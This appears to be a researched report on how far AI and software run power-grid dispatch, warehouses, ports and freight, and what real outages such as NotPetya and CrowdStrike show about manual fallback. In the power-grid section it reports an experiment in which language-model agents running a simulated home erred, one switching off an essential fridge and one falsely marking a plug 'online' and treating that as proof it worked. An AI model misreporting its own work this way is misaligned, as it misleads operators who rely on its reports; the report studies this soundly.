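Pressure to follow the software may also weaken human approval as a safeguard. British battery owners have complained for years about "skips", in which the control room passes over a cheaper unit that could have done the job. NESO is setting a target to reduce skips and building tools to monitor them, which is reasonable because they cost money. But an engineer who rejects the optimiser's list because something looks wrong may create a skip and have to explain it, while accepting the list needs no explanation. A falling skip rate could therefore mean that the advice has improved or that engineers have stopped questioning it. NESO could distinguish the two only by recording how often engineers change the advice and how often those changes turn out to be right.

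Good records matter even more for learned models, because their reasoning is harder to reconstruct than an optimiser's. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

Faster dispatch would leave engineers even less time for judgement. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026) includes plans to investigate dispatch in steps of less than a minute, on a trials platform separate from the live grid. No engineer could review hundreds of instructions at that speed. People would have to set limits in advance and step in only when something went wrong, as they already do with faster kinds of automatic control.

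### Volta

Volta is NESO's programme for bringing machine learning into scheduling and dispatch. It is due to work roughly as follows:

1. Learned models predict demand, generation, flows through cables to other countries, and the state of the transmission network. They keep adjusting as new data arrives.
2. Other software combines the predictions into several scenarios, so that engineers can see the risks as well as the most likely outcome.
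3. An optimiser plans the coming hours as a linked sequence of steps.
4. A second optimiser works out what to do now, and engineers see the result on a decision-support screen.

Linking the steps matters most for batteries. A battery that holds 100 megawatt-hours and can deliver 50 MW will be empty after two hours at full output. An optimiser that considers only the next five minutes might use it at five o'clock to save £90 per megawatt-hour and have nothing left at seven, when the alternative costs £200. A linked plan would keep the energy for seven o'clock.

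NESO has divided the work among several partners. Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab X, is working on the main dispatch tool, which NESO calls the Grand Optimiser. IBM and the University of Oxford are working on a real-time demand predictor, and the Smith Institute on checking the results. Another project, a scheduling adviser, would recommend which generators to line up between four hours and a day ahead. Engineers now do this through a largely manual 47-step process, according to NESO's *Volta* registration document. This is probably where AI could save them the most work and where their skills would fade fastest if they stopped practising.

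None of this is yet a routine part of live dispatch. Ahmadi's *Control room evolution* gives a timetable from late 2025. The demand predictor and the scheduling adviser would begin "shadowing" in the control room around the third quarter of 2026, making recommendations from live data while engineers keep using the existing system. Trials of the complete system would come later. NESO's digital plan, published in June 2026, lists the scheduling adviser and the Grand Optimiser among its projects for the two years to March 2028. The demand predictor is closer to use, because NESO planned to build it into its existing prediction tool during 2026.

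It is not yet clear how much of the decision-making Volta will leave to engineers. Ahmadi describes the goal as "enhanced or automated" decision support, and the two would create quite different levels of dependence. Engineers will stay in practice if the tools only help them compare options, but if the tools make the decision and engineers confirm it, returning to the manual method could become hard within a few years.

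### Battery bidding

The clearest use of AI controllers on the grid is probably outside the control room, in software that trades electricity for battery owners. A battery's owner makes money by buying electricity when it is cheap, selling it when it is expensive, and offering fast response to the grid operator. Bidding software such as Tesla's Autobidder uses price forecasts and the battery's charge to make offers to the market. The owner sets limits in advance, and normally nobody approves each offer. The battery charges or discharges when the market accepts an offer, so bidding software that uses a learned model to choose its offers is an AI controller.

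It is unclear how much battery capacity owners trade in this way. ERCOT lists bidding and battery dispatch among the possible uses of machine learning, but does not say how many owners have adopted it. Even a count of automated batteries would not show how widely machine learning is used, since many could be using ordinary optimisation with fixed rules.

An owner who lost the software could still run the battery on a simple daily schedule, charging when solar power is plentiful and discharging in the evening, though it would earn less. Grid operators have more reason to worry about many batteries acting together. If 100 batteries of 50 MW each switched from charging to discharging at the same price, their combined output would swing by 10 GW. ERCOT already forecasts the charge of each battery, and says it may next predict when batteries will charge and discharge. Its learned models would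 then partly be predicting the behaviour of other companies' software.

### Language models as grid operators

Language models have mostly entered grid operations as assistants. eGridGPT, developed at the American national laboratory NREL (now NLR), is a proposed tool that would advise control room operators and check its suggestions in a simulation of the grid. GridMind, a research prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, lets engineers request a contingency analysis in ordinary language, while conventional programs do the calculations. In July 2025, the Californian grid operator CAISO announced a pilot of Genie, a commercial tool, initially to help staff search and summarise reports of equipment outages.

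More ambitious uses are still proposals. In August 2025, ERCOT suggested that a language model could recommend emergency actions such as cutting power to some customers, but warned that such models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles. Models have improved a great deal since then. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is now funding AI tools to support operators in real time. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in power systems and three other fields, found the same gaps in all of them, including a lack of standard safety tests and inadequate human oversight.

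One of the few experiments on how such agents behave in a power cut used a simulated home. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, connected nine language models to Home Assistant, a popular program for controlling household devices. They told each model to act like a grid operator. It had to charge an electric car before the outage, use the car's battery to keep essential devices running, and afterwards return everything to its previous state. The researchers gave four hours' warning, one hour or none, and ran 15 versions of each case with two sets of instructions, for a total of 810 runs across the nine models.

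The models differed enormously. With the original instructions, the best one fixed 96% of the faults left by the outage and the worst 20%. An automatic tool then rewrote the instructions to improve performance, with mixed results:

| Model | Instructions | Essential demand met | Car battery left | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.8-27b | Original | 84% | 20% | 94% |
| qwen3.8-27b | Rewritten | 62% | 28% | 94% |
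| deepseek-v4.1-flash | Original | 93% | 15% | 96% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | Rewritten | 77% | 20% | 94% |

Under the rewritten instructions, six of the nine models saved more of the car's battery but supplied less power to essential devices, such as medical equipment. Both goals were legitimate, since the household needed 30% of the battery to evacuate, but nobody had asked for this trade-off. A grid operator who changed an agent's instructions to save money could lose some reliability in the same way.

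Some of the mistakes would have been serious in a control room. One model switched off the fridge, which was labelled essential. Another responded to a disaster alert by drafting a software bug report. A third could not reconnect a television plug, so it sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online" and then took that status as proof that the plug was working. A false reading like this could mislead the operator and every other program using the same data.

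The experiment is weak evidence about how the best AI systems would run a real grid. The nine models were mostly small or inexpensive, each had at most ten minutes and 30 steps, and all the tests used one simulated home. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The false "online" status is still the most worrying result, because an engineer who relies on an agent's own report would have no reason to withhold approval.

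## How software runs warehouses, ports and freight, and what manual working would take

People have more time to react to a failure in freight than in a power grid. A parcel can usually wait an hour without harm, and most containers can wait a day. Operators manage these movements mostly with databases and conventional optimisation, and use learned models mainly to make predictions, read documents and recognise objects. Whether people could take over therefore depends less on replacing AI than on whether staff know where the goods are and can physically reach them.

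### A parcel's route through a warehouse

Suppose a customer orders a kettle from a large online shop. The warehouse management system, which is essentially a database, looks up where the kettles are. Many large warehouses put new stock wherever there is room, so the kettles may be in a dozen places among books and dog food, and only the database has a record of them all. Fixed rules or an optimiser then choose which kettle to send and which other orders to collect with it.

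In a robotic warehouse, a low mobile robot drives under a shelf unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a site in Kent where Amazon uses robots called Hercules. At some newer sites, a robotic arm may pick the items instead of a worker. Fortune (2024) reports that Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, opened with eight different robot systems, including an arm called Sparrow that uses AI to grasp items. Sparrow is an AI controller in the strict sense, because a learned model recognises each object and the arm acts on the result.

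A machine may then pack the kettle, and another robotic arm, Robin, sorts the parcel for dispatch, according to Amazon. People still loaded the lorries at the Tennessee warehouse that Fortune visited.

### Keeping robots out of each other's way

Planning a path for one robot is easy, but the number of possible joint moves grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each of ten robots can go forward, turn left, turn right, turn round or wait, they have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible joint moves in a single step. Classical methods avoid most of this search, and two of them are simple enough to follow by hand.

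Suppose robots A and B would both reach the same crossing at step 3. In prioritised planning, the software plans A's route first and reserves the crossing for that step. It then plans B's route around the reservation, so B waits one step. In conflict-based search, the software first plans each robot's route as if it were alone. It finds the collision, then tries keeping A out of the crossing at step 3 and, separately, keeping B out. If a third robot is close behind B, making B wait delays two robots, so the software makes A wait instead.

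Amazon has begun adding learned models to this job. In July 2025 it announced its one millionth robot and an AI system called DeepFleet, which it compared to traffic management for a city. Amazon promised that DeepFleet would improve the robots' travel times by 10% (The Robot Report). The company had 1.56 million employees at the end of 2024, or about three for every two robots (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

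Amazon Robotics' paper *DeepFleet* (2025), published a month later, describes four learned models that predict how robots will move. The researchers tested each model on 60-second traffic forecasts for seven warehouse floors excluded from the training data. The best model overall uses data on each robot and its nearest neighbours. Its predicted paths were off by about 8.7 metres on average, after an adjustment for differences in timing, but its estimate of the share of time lost to congestion was off by only 3.4%. A much larger model that represented the floor as an image was off by 187% on the same congestion measure.

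The public evidence doesn't settle whether DeepFleet sets the robots' routes or advises an older planner. The researchers presented congestion forecasting and adaptive routing as applications still to be built on these models, and hoped "eventually" to use them for more than simulation. Amazon, however, announced that DeepFleet was already coordinating robots, though it may have been running a different version. If Amazon lost DeepFleet but still had the older planner, journeys would take about 11% longer (1 ÷ 0.9), which would be expensive but would not stop the warehouse.

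Amazon's product announcements are a poor guide to what its warehouses need. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms, and an AI agent that advises warehouse managers. By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay, though it said it would keep the underlying technology. In June 2026 it unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts (Reuters, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026).

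### Planning the delivery round

Once the kettle is on a van, vehicle routing software uses classical optimisation to set the order of the stops. Suppose a depot stands on a straight road with three customers, 4 km east, 5 km west and 15 km east of it.

| Method | Order of stops | Distance, including the return |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive to the nearest remaining customer | 4 km east, 5 km west, 15 km east | 4 + 9 + 20 + 15 = 48 km |
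| Best route | 4 km east, 15 km east, 5 km west | 4 + 11 + 20 + 5 = 40 km |

A van can visit three stops in only six different orders, few enough for anyone to check, but twenty stops allow about 2.4 billion billion. Routing programs therefore usually start with a reasonable route and improve it by swapping stops, while keeping within the van's capacity and meeting any promised delivery times. A learned model may predict the travel time for each stretch of road, but yesterday's times would often be good enough.

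A dispatcher with a map can usually find a usable route, if not the best one. In this example, the crude method requires 20% more driving. A firm with spare vans could handle the extra driving, but one whose drivers already work full shifts would have to leave some parcels behind.

### A container's route through a port

The kettle probably entered the country in a container, which dockworkers or machines had to find among thousands of others. A terminal operating system records each container's number, weight, destination and position in the yard. Like the warehouse system, it is mainly a database, with an optimiser that plans the stacking. If a container is equally likely to be anywhere in a stack of five, a crane has to move two others on average before it can lift the right one. Good stacking plans reduce these extra moves by putting the containers that will leave soonest on top.

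Customs clearance runs on structured electronic messages. The shipping line sends a list of the cargo, customs officials or their software reply with a release or a hold, and the terminal keeps the container until it has a release. Fixed rules can handle most of this, and learned models help with messier inputs such as scanned documents. Bylett (2026) reports in *AI commercial returns questioned…* a survey of 103 port-industry experts in which 62% of companies were using AI, or exploring its use, to extract information from shipping documents.

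At the terminal gate, cameras and radio tags identify the lorry and its container. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes gates where software captures this information and a clerk checks it from an office. The ten largest American container ports had all automated some processes of this kind by June 2023, but only four had automated equipment for moving containers. Nine of ten large foreign ports had such equipment.

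At Shanghai's highly automated Yangshan phase IV terminal, one system schedules 29 quay cranes, 121 yard cranes and 155 driverless vehicles, according to operator figures in People's Daily's *How Shanghai powers the world's fastest port operations?* (2026). The terminal handled more than 8 million TEU (20-foot container equivalents) in 2025. People still drive the quay cranes by joystick, from control rooms more than 30 km away and in some cases over 100 km away. Central scheduling of this type can run entirely on classical algorithms, so the article's phrase "digital brain" is weak evidence of how much AI the system contains.

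Driverless lorries have also started working outside the terminal. The port had 89 by the end of 2025, and they had carried more than 750,000 TEU, less than a tenth of what the terminal handles in a year. At Fuzhou, further south, the terminal system assigns jobs and driverless vehicles plan their own routes, according to *日运3000箱，无人运输车让码头运货有多省心？* (周, 杜 and 李, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The report says six vehicles can move 3,000 containers a day, but in December 2025 the vehicles' monthly total had only just passed 10,000 TEU, or about 330 a day. The 3,000 figure therefore probably describes a peak or what the vehicles could do in principle.

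China plans to use more AI in its ports and shipping. Bylett reports a government programme of 22 applications, ten for efficiency and nine for safety. Shanghai's port operator already uses AI to help maintain cranes and plan where containers go on a ship, and says it now resolves equipment faults 20% faster.

### Whether automated ports outperform staffed ones

Independent studies have not found that automated ports are far more productive than conventional ones, so there is less reason to expect a large loss of trade from returning to manual work. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation*, as summarised by the shipping magazine Hansa (2021), counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of world capacity. It concluded that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", and that a port's size, location and organisation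 mattered more. None of the 53 terminals had fully automated its quay cranes.

Most of the 34 port authorities, operators and other organisations that GAO interviewed said that process automation, such as automated gates, had improved performance, but opinions on automated cranes and vehicles were mixed. Some operators could stack containers more densely, but two said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, which they had not expected. Fog and rain can obscure the cameras on a remotely operated crane when a driver in the cab might still see, and unexpected situations need a person. GAO found no usable performance data and too little published research to draw broad conclusions, so these findings rest on informed opinion.

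Most of the other evidence comes from groups with something to gain. APM Research Lab reports that a study for the employers' association found that automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach processed containers twice as fast. In response, a union-funded study reported that the terminals had grown and taken cargo from their neighbours. According to ECTRI's *Automated container terminals promise greater efficiency*, a report by the Spanish research centre CENIT found reduced productivity at automated terminals, but PortNews' *Automation?* notes that dockworkers' organisations had commissioned the report. A 2017 industry survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which had no obvious reason to understate automation's benefits, also found that productivity was 7 to 15% lower, and that operating costs were 15 to 35% lower.

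World rankings can't show whether automation makes ports faster, because the World Bank's *The Container Port Performance Index 2025* measures how long ships spend in port, which also depends on storms, diverted shipping and congestion elsewhere. Fuzhou came first, which the Fujian provincial government (2026) credits to remote control and AI-assisted decisions. *Only One U.S. Port Makes Global Top 50* (LaRocco, 2026) reports that Los Angeles, which has automated terminals, ranked 88th and the smaller port of Philadelphia 48th.

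The studies are also getting old, and software has improved since 2021. Yangshan's operator claims about 30% more efficiency and yard capacity than traditional operations. Still, in the 2026 survey that Bylett describes, 41% of respondents named uncertain returns as the biggest obstacle to using more AI.

On this evidence, a port designed for manual work would not necessarily move fewer containers than an automated one. An automated port would struggle to switch to manual work because it no longer has the drivers, vehicles and cabs. It may also cope less well with surges. The International Transport Forum found that automation suits steady traffic better than irregular traffic, which favours flexible pools of workers. Traffic is often irregular after a disruption. When the Iran war reduced traffic through the Strait of Hormuz to a trickle in 2026, diverted ships tended to arrive at other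 ports in clusters.

### Which designs can go back to hand work

Layout largely determines what people could do if the software stopped.

| Equipment | How people could take over | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves with aisles | Walk the aisles with paper lists | Needs a recent printout of what is where |
| Shelves carried by robots | Stop the robots and walk onto the floor | Shelves stand in tight blocks, and people can reach only the outer ones |
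| Cube-storage grid | Lift bins out from above | No aisles, and most bins lie under others |
| Port gate | Clerks check documents and container numbers | Staff numbers |
| Crane with a working cab | A driver climbs up | Trained drivers |
| Remotely driven crane with no usable cab | Repair the link or bring in a mobile crane | Few mobile cranes can reach across a large ship |
| Driverless yard vehicle | Bring in tractors and trailers | Vehicles as well as drivers |

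A cube-storage grid is a solid block of stacked bins with robots running on rails across the top. It saves space by eliminating the aisles that a person would need to reach the bins. In a stack of 12, a randomly chosen bin has 5.5 others above it on average. The robots leave popular bins near the top, so the average for bins being retrieved is lower, but someone standing on the grid with a hoist would still fill very few orders.

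Port gates can be run manually at full scale. One operator told GAO that before automation its gate clerks dealt in person with nearly 5,000 lorries a day. Replacing Yangshan's 155 driverless vehicles would be harder. If one tractor replaced each vehicle and ran three shifts a day, seven days a week, with each driver working five days, the terminal would need 155 tractors and about 650 drivers (155 × 3 × 7 ÷ 5).

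Every option in the table depends on staff having a usable record of where things are. A warehouse with wide aisles but no stock list could be worse off than a robotic one that has lost only its traffic predictions. Printing the list every night would cost very little, but it would be partly wrong by the afternoon.

### Staffing one robotic warehouse by hand

A rough calculation shows how many people a robotic warehouse might need if its robots stopped. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen for illustration:

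- The warehouse ships 100,000 orders a day, seven days a week, with 1.5 items in each, so staff pick 150,000 items a day.
- A person picks 300 items an hour when robots bring the shelves, and 60 an hour on foot with a paper list.
- Each picker works seven productive hours a day, five days a week.
- The stock list survives and people can reach the shelves.

| | With robots | By hand |
|---|---|---|
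| Items per picker per day | 2,100 | 420 |
| Pickers needed each day | 72 | 358 |
| Pickers on the payroll | 100 | 500 |

The warehouse is therefore short of 400 pickers. If it can borrow 100 people from other work at once and then recruit and train 50 a week, it needs six weeks to add the other 300. In the first week it has 200 pickers and ships 40% of its normal orders, and output then rises by 10 percentage points a week. By the time it returns to full output, it has shipped 1.47 million fewer orders than normal, or 2.1 weeks' worth.

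Whether six weeks is too long depends on the customers. Most people who want a kettle can buy one somewhere else. If the warehouse cut all its customers' orders equally, a pharmacy chain that relied on it alone and held ten days of stock would run out after about 20 days, while one with 15 days of stock would just get through.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast people pick by hand. At 100 items an hour, the warehouse needs 300 pickers and recovers in two weeks, while at 30 it needs 1,000 and takes 16 weeks to recover. The estimate also leaves out restocking, which people would have to do by hand.

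The extra staffing looks more manageable across a whole company. The Robot Report cites an estimate that Amazon's delivery arm handled 16.1 million orders a day in 2023, equivalent to 161 of these imaginary warehouses. They would need about 64,000 extra pickers, or roughly 5% of the 1.2 million people who GeekWire says work in Amazon's warehouses. But the extra pickers would have to be near the right buildings and able to get at the goods. Many of the goods in Shreveport would probably be out of reach, because they are kept in a multilevel system called Sequoia, which can store 30 million products, and thousands of mobile robots fetch them.

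### What dockworkers' disputes show about leverage

Dockworkers can still stop a port by walking out, so employers have to bargain with them. In October 2024 they closed 36 ports on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts to container traffic for three days. Rojas (2026) explains in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts* that ships, containers and trailers queue behind the idle cranes, so each hour of a strike costs more than the one before. According to Rojas, the union then won a contract that bans only cranes that need no people at all, so employers can still install cranes that let one person do more.

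A small group can have this leverage if its work is hard to bypass. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, roughly 2% of the ports' workers, were negotiating a new contract. They inspect lorries at the gates and guard the terminals. The employers' association said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). As the deadline arrived on 20 November, more than 110 trade associations called for a settlement (Schuler, 2026, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal*). Automation was not the declared issue, but the dispute suggests that cutting a workforce by 98% would not necessarily cut its bargaining power by nearly as much.

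Operators know that automation weakens this leverage. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* says that early adopters underestimated several of its benefits, including "the effective elimination of labor-related disruptions". Some of the lost leverage probably passes to the people who keep the machines running. Amazon says its Shreveport warehouse needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Software suppliers may gain leverage too, and unlike a local technician, a supplier may be able to stop many sites at once.

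Union contracts can also preserve a manual fallback, although that is not their purpose. GAO found that some require a minimum number of union workers or reserve certain jobs for them. Employers see these terms as reducing the savings from automation, but they also keep people at the port who could do some of the work by hand if they stay in practice.

The law affects who can use this leverage and when. In Australia, the dockworkers' union is fighting plans by the port operator DP World to introduce driverless trucks at its four container terminals. The union says the programme threatens up to 1,000 jobs, about 60% of the workforce, and wants a 28-hour week at full pay for members whose jobs are at risk. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* notes that the union cannot legally strike until its contract expires in 2028. If DP World has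 replaced most of its drivers by then, a strike will stop much less of the work.

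## What happened when logistics software stopped

Real outages are the best test of how much freight can move without its usual software. The two best-documented cases are a malware attack on the shipping company Maersk in 2017 and a faulty security update in July 2024. Both stopped companies that relied on shared software and central records, as AI-run companies do, although neither began with a failure of AI.

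### How NotPetya spread through Maersk

On 27 June 2017 Maersk, whose ships had about 15% of the world's container capacity, lost most of its Windows computers to malware called NotPetya. The malware arrived through an automatic update to a program for filing taxes in Ukraine. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, described the attack two years later in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*. An administrator whose password worked across the whole network had logged on to the tax server the day before. NotPetya stole those credentials and infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes.

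Maersk had installed the patch for the Windows flaw that NotPetya exploited, but the malware had other ways to spread. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, guessed that NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 machines if the company had given administrators elevated access only for a specific job and a limited time.

Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours, far too long to matter. In the Copenhagen office, eight of 3,492 computers still worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. The internet telephones had failed too. Banks put the final damage at 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications. (He also counted more infected servers than Maersk had in total, so these figures are approximate.)

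### The terminals that stopped

Ships kept sailing normally because their crews never lost control of them. The trouble was on land, where NotPetya affected 17 terminals run by Maersk's port company, APM Terminals (The Maritime Executive), out of 76 worldwide (Fortune, 2017). UNCTAD's *Case Study 16* describes how, at the terminal near Mumbai, containers piled up outside the port and lorries clogged the roads inland.

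Three days after the attack, APM Terminals' *Cyber-attack update* (2017) listed six ports that had resumed work since the day before, including Algeciras and Buenos Aires, all at reduced productivity. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that Maersk's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed from 27 June to 1 July, longer than the maximum of two days that the company's chief executive gave investors for how long affected terminals could not move cargo.

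Maersk's two terminals in Rotterdam provide something close to a natural experiment. Cranes at the older terminal worked independently of the central system, so staff could handle containers manually, and it partly reopened on the Friday after the attack. Maersk's fully automated flagship terminal was still idle, according to DutchNews.nl's *Smart port in Rotterdam confounded by cyber attack* (2017). According to Port Strategy's *APMT terminals re-open after cyber crash* (2017), its gate was open again by 5 July, and Maersk expected to start working ships and trains there the next day. Ships therefore waited about nine days at the automated terminal and three at the older one. The malware may not have hit both terminals equally hard, but they had the same owner and were disrupted in the same city and week. The result fits the earlier point that equipment with no place for a driver is the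 hardest to run by hand.

### Rebuilding from a hard drive in Lagos

Microsoft could break NotPetya's encryption, but only one machine at a time, so Banks chose to rebuild the Windows network from scratch. For that he needed Active Directory, the central register of users and computers that Windows PCs use to check who is logging on and what they may access. NotPetya had knocked out Maersk's copies. Maersk had backups of other data, but the index to them was on an infected server.

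One copy of Maersk's directory survived because a 48-hour power cut in Lagos had taken the local server offline before the malware arrived. An administrator removed the hard drive, and the company sent its jet to collect it. Banks thinks this saved up to four weeks. Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, described part of the recovery period as "an extinction-level event" and attributed the copy's survival to luck in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*.

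About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined Maersk's own technical staff, and sales teams learned to set up PCs. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said they reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, which would normally have taken six months. Business was roughly normal after two weeks, though Banks says full recovery took three months.

### How much Maersk moved by hand

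Snabe told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that volume fell by only 20% and that staff handled the other 80% manually (Cullen, 2018). They organised the work with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. If each shop had still received 80% of its deliveries, one with two days of stock could have lasted ten days, by the formula given earlier. But 80% is an average, and a shop whose goods were inside the automated Rotterdam terminal received nothing.

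Maersk's accounts suggest that the shortfall outlasted the rebuilding. In its *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017), Maersk blamed the recovery for a 2.5% fall in its shipping volumes from a year earlier, while the market grew by 5%. Its volumes had grown by 2% in the previous quarter. If they would otherwise have grown by 2% again, Maersk lost 4.4% of the quarter's volume, or about four of its 92 days of normal trade. A 20% drop in volumes would have to last 20 days to cause that loss, or 33 days to cause the larger loss if Maersk would otherwise have kept pace with the market. Some customers had probably booked with other lines and were slow to come back.

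Customs paperwork could have stopped far more cargo than the cranes did. Banks says 95% of containers still arrived on time because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the documents afterwards. Dockworkers could not have made up for the lack of that permission by working harder. Banks credits the permission to Maersk's openness about the attack, but the authorities might have refused a smaller, less well-known firm.

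Maersk first told investors that the attack would cost $200 million to $300 million, then narrowed the range to $250 million to $300 million, according to CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*. Banks has since given higher figures, most recently $700 million before any lost revenue. The estimates for investors are probably more reliable, since Maersk made them while preparing its accounts. None of these figures includes other companies' losses. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) studied NotPetya's victims and their customers, and found that disruption to the customers multiplied the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

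### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a small file of new patterns to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file called for a check on 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

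The mismatch had been there since February. Earlier files, and the ones CrowdStrike used for testing, had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so Falcon never read a 21st input. The program that checked new files before release was also written for 21 inputs.

The faulty file held conventional pattern-matching rules and was separate from Falcon's AI models. Customers could protect themselves from bad releases of the main software by staying one or two versions behind, but they could not do this with the pattern files, which CrowdStrike did not release in stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had by then crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

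Many machines that already had the file kept crashing after CrowdStrike withdrew it, because Falcon's driver loads early in startup and crashed them before they could download a correction. According to GeekWire, staff had to start each one in safe mode, which does not load most such drivers, and delete the file. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of the usual number of machines were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

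### Why Delta took five days

American, United and Delta all halted flights on 19 July but recovered at very different speeds. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that American had largely recovered by that evening and cancelled only 51 of its main flights the next day. United took three days and cancelled more than 1,400 flights. Delta took five days and cancelled about 7,000, which disrupted 1.3 million customers. Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and had relatively few cancellations.

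The number of broken machines only partly explains why Delta cancelled almost five times as many flights as United. United had to repair more than 26,000 computers and devices one at a time, according to Reason Foundation's *Airlines should learn from CrowdStrike outage*, while Delta says it reset 40,000 servers. Delta therefore had perhaps one and a half times as much to repair.

Delta's bigger problem was losing track of its crews. Its tracking program could not process so many changes, and was still behind after technicians restarted it. Each cancelled flight left pilots and attendants in the wrong city, or waiting until they had used up their legal working hours, which caused more cancellations. On Monday, three days after the update, Delta still cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30% of its schedule, according to Fortune (2024). Based on a schedule of that size, 7,000 cancellations in five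 days come to roughly a third of all its flights.

Southwest had suffered a similar collapse in December 2022, when a winter storm overwhelmed its crew-scheduling system. KQED's *Why Is Delta Air Lines Still Struggling to Recover* (2024) reports that Southwest cancelled nearly 17,000 flights over 15 days. No bad update was involved, so the case is good evidence that losing track of crews can keep an airline grounded after the original cause has gone.

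The blame at Delta is less clear. Delta said that 60% of its critical applications, including backups, ran on Windows, so the backups failed along with the main systems. Microsoft's lawyer replied that Delta had apparently not modernised its technology. American's chief executive credited tools that track aircraft and crews, but gave few details. Delta estimated in a filing that it lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million, but saved $50 million on fuel (Fox Business, *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*).

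### Ports, food and cars since 2021

DP World Australia cut its own internet connection on 10 November 2023 after finding intruders in its network. Its four terminals handle about 40% of the country's container trade. Cranes could still unload ships, but lorries could not collect the containers, and about 30,000 piled up. The gates reopened after three days, and the company took another week to clear the backlog.

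The meat company JBS recovered fastest. In mid-2021, ransomware stopped its American beef plants and disrupted its Australian ones. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2021) reports that operations halted for several days. JBS paid the attackers $11 million, although it said its backups had survived and that it lost less than one day's production worldwide.

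United Natural Foods, the main supplier of the American grocery chain Whole Foods, shut down its network in June 2025 after an intrusion. Some shops had bare shelves while staff shipped what they could using manual workarounds, and the company took about three weeks to restore its main systems. It estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. Its annual sales are around $31 billion, so it kept about four-fifths of its usual sales over those three weeks, roughly the same share as Maersk.

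Jaguar Land Rover did much worse, making almost no cars for five weeks after it shut down its systems because of a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. A car plant needs thousands of different parts to arrive in the right order, which is much harder to organise by telephone than a delivery of tinned food. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, with suppliers and dealers bearing much of the loss.

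Ransomware disabled ordering and shipping at the Japanese brewer Asahi in late September 2025. The breweries were intact but had to stop for several days because the company could not process orders. Staff then took orders by telephone, by fax and in person. October beer sales were about 90% of the previous year's, but soft drink sales were only about 60%. Electronic ordering resumed in December.

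| Case | Cause | What stopped | What continued | Share of normal volume | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Malware | 17 terminals, bookings | Ships; cargo by improvised means | About 80% | 10 days to rebuild, 3 months in full | $250–300 million |
| JBS, 2021 | Ransomware | Meat plants | Plants elsewhere | Less than a day's output lost | Several days | $11 million ransom, plus lost output |
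| DP World Australia, 2023 | Intrusion, then shutdown | Lorry traffic at 4 terminals | Unloading of ships | Almost none through the gates | 3 days, plus a week of backlog | Not published |
| Delta, 2024 | Faulty update | Check-in, crew tracking | A reduced schedule | About two-thirds | 5 days | $500 million |
| United Natural Foods, 2025 | Intrusion, then shutdown | Ordering, deliveries | Manual shipments | About 80% | 3 weeks | $350–400 million in sales |
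| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Intrusion, then shutdown | Car production | Very little | Almost none | 5 weeks to first restart | £1.9 billion, economy-wide |
| Asahi, 2025 | Ransomware | Orders, shipping, brewing | Orders by telephone and fax | About 90% for beer, 60% for soft drinks | Over 2 months for electronic orders | No full estimate |

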